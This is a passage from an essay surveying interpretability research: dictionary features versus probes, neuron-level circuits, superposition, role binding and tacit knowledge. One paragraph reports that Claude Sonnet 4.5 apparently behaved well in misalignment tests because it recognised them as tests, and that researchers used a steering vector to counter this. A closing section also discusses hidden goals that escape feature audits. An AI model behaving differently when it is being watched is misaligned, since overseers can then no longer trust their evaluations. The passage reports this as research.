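Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that use dictionary features with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They chose conditions in which a dictionary might help, such as few labelled examples or many wrong labels. Logistic regression did better on average in every condition. The researchers also used dictionary features to spot misleading patterns in a dataset, but simpler methods gave similar results. They don't rule out that dictionaries help with other tasks.

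At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Dictionary features again did worse than linear probes. In March 2025 the team announced that it would make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December it had changed its strategy more broadly, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems where it can measure progress.

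Nanda's example of the new approach is a steering vector. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but apparently because it recognised them as tests. The researchers computed the vector as the difference between activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting it seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again.

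None of this counts against directions in general, because linear probes and steering vectors are directions too. Researchers fit a probe's direction to the concept they care about, whereas a dictionary's directions are fixed before anyone names the concept, so the nearest one may be narrower than the concept, broader, or slightly different from it. Fixing the directions first is a disadvantage when researchers already know which concept they want to study, but it helps when they don't.

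### The complexity tax

Even an accurate dictionary of features can make an explanation longer than it needs to be. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. They needed ten features to describe the number of characters in a line, although it is one quantity that varies along one curve. If the line width also took ten features, explaining how the model compares the two could involve up to 100 connections. In the geometric account, an attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other.

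A few active features and a point on the curve can describe the same activation, so they don't conclude that the features are wrong. They found the features best for getting oriented, the six-dimensional subspace best for interventions, and the curve best for understanding how the model builds the count and compares it with the width. But fitting the curve took the researchers a lot of time and was possible only because they knew which number to plot. Nobody knows how to do the same for a concept such as irony.

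A larger dictionary can make a model harder to explain. Lewis Smith, a member of the DeepMind team, gave an example in 2024 of a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough dictionary might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". With 20 colours and 20 shapes, it might learn 400 directions instead of 40. Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe each input with few active directions, which favours combinations because a red triangle then needs one direction instead of two. But a list of combinations hides the fact that colour and shape vary separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one direction for every text in its training data.

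### The return to neurons

Researchers first built explanations from single neurons. They gave this up because the same neuron often responded to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition.

In many current models, a neuron's activity is the product of two readings of the residual stream $x$:

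$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The reading along $g$ works as a gate. When it is well below zero, the neuron's activity is close to zero whatever the reading along $u$ is. When $g \cdot x = 2$, the first factor is about 1.76, so the activity is about 1.76 if $u \cdot x = 1$ and about −1.76 if $u \cdot x = -1$. A neuron can therefore do different things at its positive and negative ends, which researchers call its poles.

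Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to account for one behaviour. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". A circuit is a small set of neurons, with each neuron counted separately at each token. To test one, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and measured the difference $m$ between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms:

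$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the rest unchanged. If the circuit includes all the neurons that matter, this should remove the preference for the right verb.

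Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than dictionary features, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. First, other researchers had often measured the output of the feedforward layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together, and called the coordinates of that output neurons. Using the activities before the mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from the method of choosing neurons. The common method estimates each neuron's influence by averaging over ten steps between two versions of a sentence. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values and needs only one step. With RelP, about 200 neurons, in a model that has about 459,000 at every token, gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the advantage of dictionary features disappeared.

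The researchers chose the neurons from 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others built from the same templates, so the result covers a narrow and regular behaviour. People also may not be able to understand a circuit just because it is small. To address this, the researchers present a case study of a question that requires the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

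### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

Cammarata makes a more sweeping claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons in the image network InceptionV1. He and Chris Olah had supposed that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. In October 2026 he wrote that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

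Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he adopted architectural changes that researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He kept the network's size and training data the same. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If lack of room caused networks to mix unrelated concepts, the smaller ones should have mixed more of them instead.

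Findings about neurons in language models have changed sharply since 2023. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, including those that also have minor related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%.

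These percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so with a lower threshold it counts as responding to more concepts. The percentages also depend on the tools used. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and advises against relying on the exact numbers.

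Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as growth. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A sufficiently flexible story could connect almost any two meanings after the fact, so watching a neuron change during training gives more convincing evidence than finding a plausible link between its final meanings. Cammarata says he has seen this pattern of growth wherever he has looked.

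Even if superposition explains few of the mixed neurons, neurons could still be the wrong parts to build explanations from. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways in which a neuron can respond to several concepts. In the simplest, a network stores two features at right angles to each other, but not along the axes. If the features lie along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to give each feature its own neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the directions of greatest variation explained the network more completely and more clearly than its neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that later architectures made neurons easier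 to interpret.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its feedforward layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts the router chose, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

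AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' activations. Using only a description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy test. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values a model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

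inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons grew faster than the share fell:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
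| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because those account for the choice between two verb forms, whereas these numbers are how many neurons a model needs to keep nearly all its predictions intact. But the complexity tax evidently applies to neurons too, since a person could understand each of 286,000 neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together.

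The 92.2% figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% when all of them were ranked together. In two other models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. Nobody has yet checked for this effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

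All these tests use ordinary text, so a description that predicts a neuron well on sampled text may fail in the unusual situations where a model does something new. Those situations matter if interpretability is to reveal problems before they appear, as Elhage and colleagues hoped, a goal testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### What counts as one meaning?

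In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what makes them respond. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a direction makes the model more likely to output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

That figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its only effect on the output is to add "John", but the texts that activate it are about both computer security and the Bible, and an automatic description based on those texts doesn't mention the name.

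*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from choices about what to require of a unit. Researchers have variously required that it respond to a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept reliably, fit a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. The John neuron fails the first requirement and seems to meet the fourth. A low rate of mixed outputs therefore doesn't show that people could guess from a text which neurons will be active. The lens is also limited to single-token concepts.

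### A neuron writes along a direction

Neurons and directions are closely related. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Whenever neuron $i$ is active, it adds its activity $a_i$ times a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream. A neuron with the output vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activity of 3 has the same effect as adding $3w$ in the two-dimensional example at the start.

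Later neurons don't receive a labelled list of which earlier ones were active. They take dot products with the total. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, the gate of a later neuron reads

$$g \cdot x = g \cdot x_0 + \sum_i a_i\,(g \cdot w_i)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting embedding. The strength of the connection from neuron $i$ is therefore the dot product $g \cdot w_i$. Someone who explains a model with neurons still needs the geometry to work out which neurons affect which.

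The neurons also have to share the dimensions of the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so most of their output vectors can't be at right angles to one another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons of a feedforward layer, partly because superposition in both places would cause too much interference. On this view, explanations should be built from neurons in the feedforward layers and from directions in the residual stream.

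Shone and Dunlap's other results depend on the geometry too. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which requires those layers to use similar coordinates. Neurons' output vectors also steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with dictionaries, a component tends to detect a concept less well if researchers didn't fit it to that concept.

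### Who did what to whom

Even a readable list of active neurons or directions can omit how the concepts are related. For example, a sum of word vectors can't distinguish "The actor will see the chef" from "The chef will see the actor", because both sentences contain the same words. If "actor" is $(1, 0)$ and "chef" is $(0, 1)$, the two nouns add up to $(1, 1)$ in either order.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways around this. One is to transform each vector according to its role before adding. If $x$ is the subject and $y$ the object,

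$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are different matrices. Suppose $A$ copies a vector into the first two of four coordinates and $B$ copies it into the last two. The first sentence becomes $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and the second $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, so a probe can read the subject from the first two coordinates. The roles don't need separate coordinates. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a large space, the direction for "actor as subject" will be nearly orthogonal to the one for "actor as object". Attention heads do something similar when they multiply an earlier token's vector by their matrices and add the result to the current token's stream.

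The formula that Zhang and McCoy use, in which a vector for an item multiplies a vector for its place, is a more structured version of the same idea. Let the role vectors be $(1, 0)$ for the subject and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the object. The first sentence is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

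Multiplying this table by $(0, 1.25)$ gives $(0, 1)$, the vector for "chef", so the chef is the object. Multiplying it by $(1, -0.75)$ gives $(1, 0)$, the vector for "actor", so the actor is the subject. These are the same two probes that separated French from music when their storage vectors overlapped, and they work here for the same reason. For the second sentence, the probes return the chef as subject and the actor as object.

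Zhang and McCoy's sentences combined 77 occupations with five verbs. The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in models trained to produce one vector per text, and fitted large language models less closely. Zhang and McCoy then used the fitted vectors to build linear probes, analogies, sparse autoencoders and interventions, without fitting each one to the activations. These performed about as well as the standard versions. The formula also predicts when analogies should work. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject adds the same vector whatever the object is, because the other terms cancel.

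A list of separate features could also account for much of this. With 77 possible subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, the formula has 159 pairs of a word and a role, and it adds one vector for each pair in a sentence. A set of 159 unrelated directions would therefore fit the same sentences at least as well. Role binding explains more only if the directions for one role predict those for another, such as the object direction for an occupation that was fitted only as a subject. Zhang and McCoy also specified the roles by hand and used a single sentence pattern, whereas real text contains clauses inside clauses and relations that grammar doesn't mark.

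If models do bind roles like this, it would complicate the other approaches. A sparse autoencoder trained on sums of the form $x + Ay$ should find two directions for every concept, $v$ and $Av$, without showing that they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. They could also explain why the best direction for a probe is often a poor one for steering. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one. A toxicity probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones would learn $Av$. Subtracting $Av$ everywhere would still leave $v$ at the toxic words. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a possibility, since nobody had shown that large models do it.

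Researchers who look for meaningful directions may miss some binding schemes. A model could attach the same arbitrary label to "actor" and to the role of subject, much as two forms can carry the same reference number. The label's direction would mean nothing by itself, because the label only serves to link the two.

### Knowledge without a feature

Features and binding rules both store information explicitly. Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that a network may also represent information without storing it explicitly. He took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula or a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, which are only a system's disposition to behave in the right way.

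A chess player probably has some representation of the board, but needn't have a separate representation of the rule for moving knights. If applying a rule always required an internal statement of it, the player would also need a rule for applying that statement, and so on. At some point the system has to apply a rule without an internal statement of it. Smith's other example is the chess program AlphaZero, which searches through many possible continuations. If it rates one move above another because of the outcome of a long search, researchers can find the rating somewhere in the program, but the reason for it may not be stored anywhere.

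This is a problem for the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to reproduce, but nothing inside them represents that goal. A language model could likewise pursue a goal that none of its features represents. Smith still thinks that searching for features can turn up examples of worrying behaviour, but a list with no worrying features wouldn't prove that the model had no such behaviour.

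In the discussion of the essay, one reader doubted whether any existing experiment could distinguish a model without explicit features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but can't usefully be described in terms of directions would be evidence against explicit features, and cited the circles for days of the week as an example. But the circles are weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because a circle still represents the day explicitly.

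Another reader replied that directions should appear wherever a network has to make a decision, since a boundary between two outcomes has a direction at right angles to it. This is a good reason to expect a direction for the decision itself, but not for each consideration that led to it, which is the gap in the AlphaZero example.

Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that knowledge can be partly interpretable even when it has no feature of its own. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as one would expect if no single neuron stored it. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Recalling a fact is a much shorter computation than searching through chess positions, and the parts of a longer computation might be harder to recognise.
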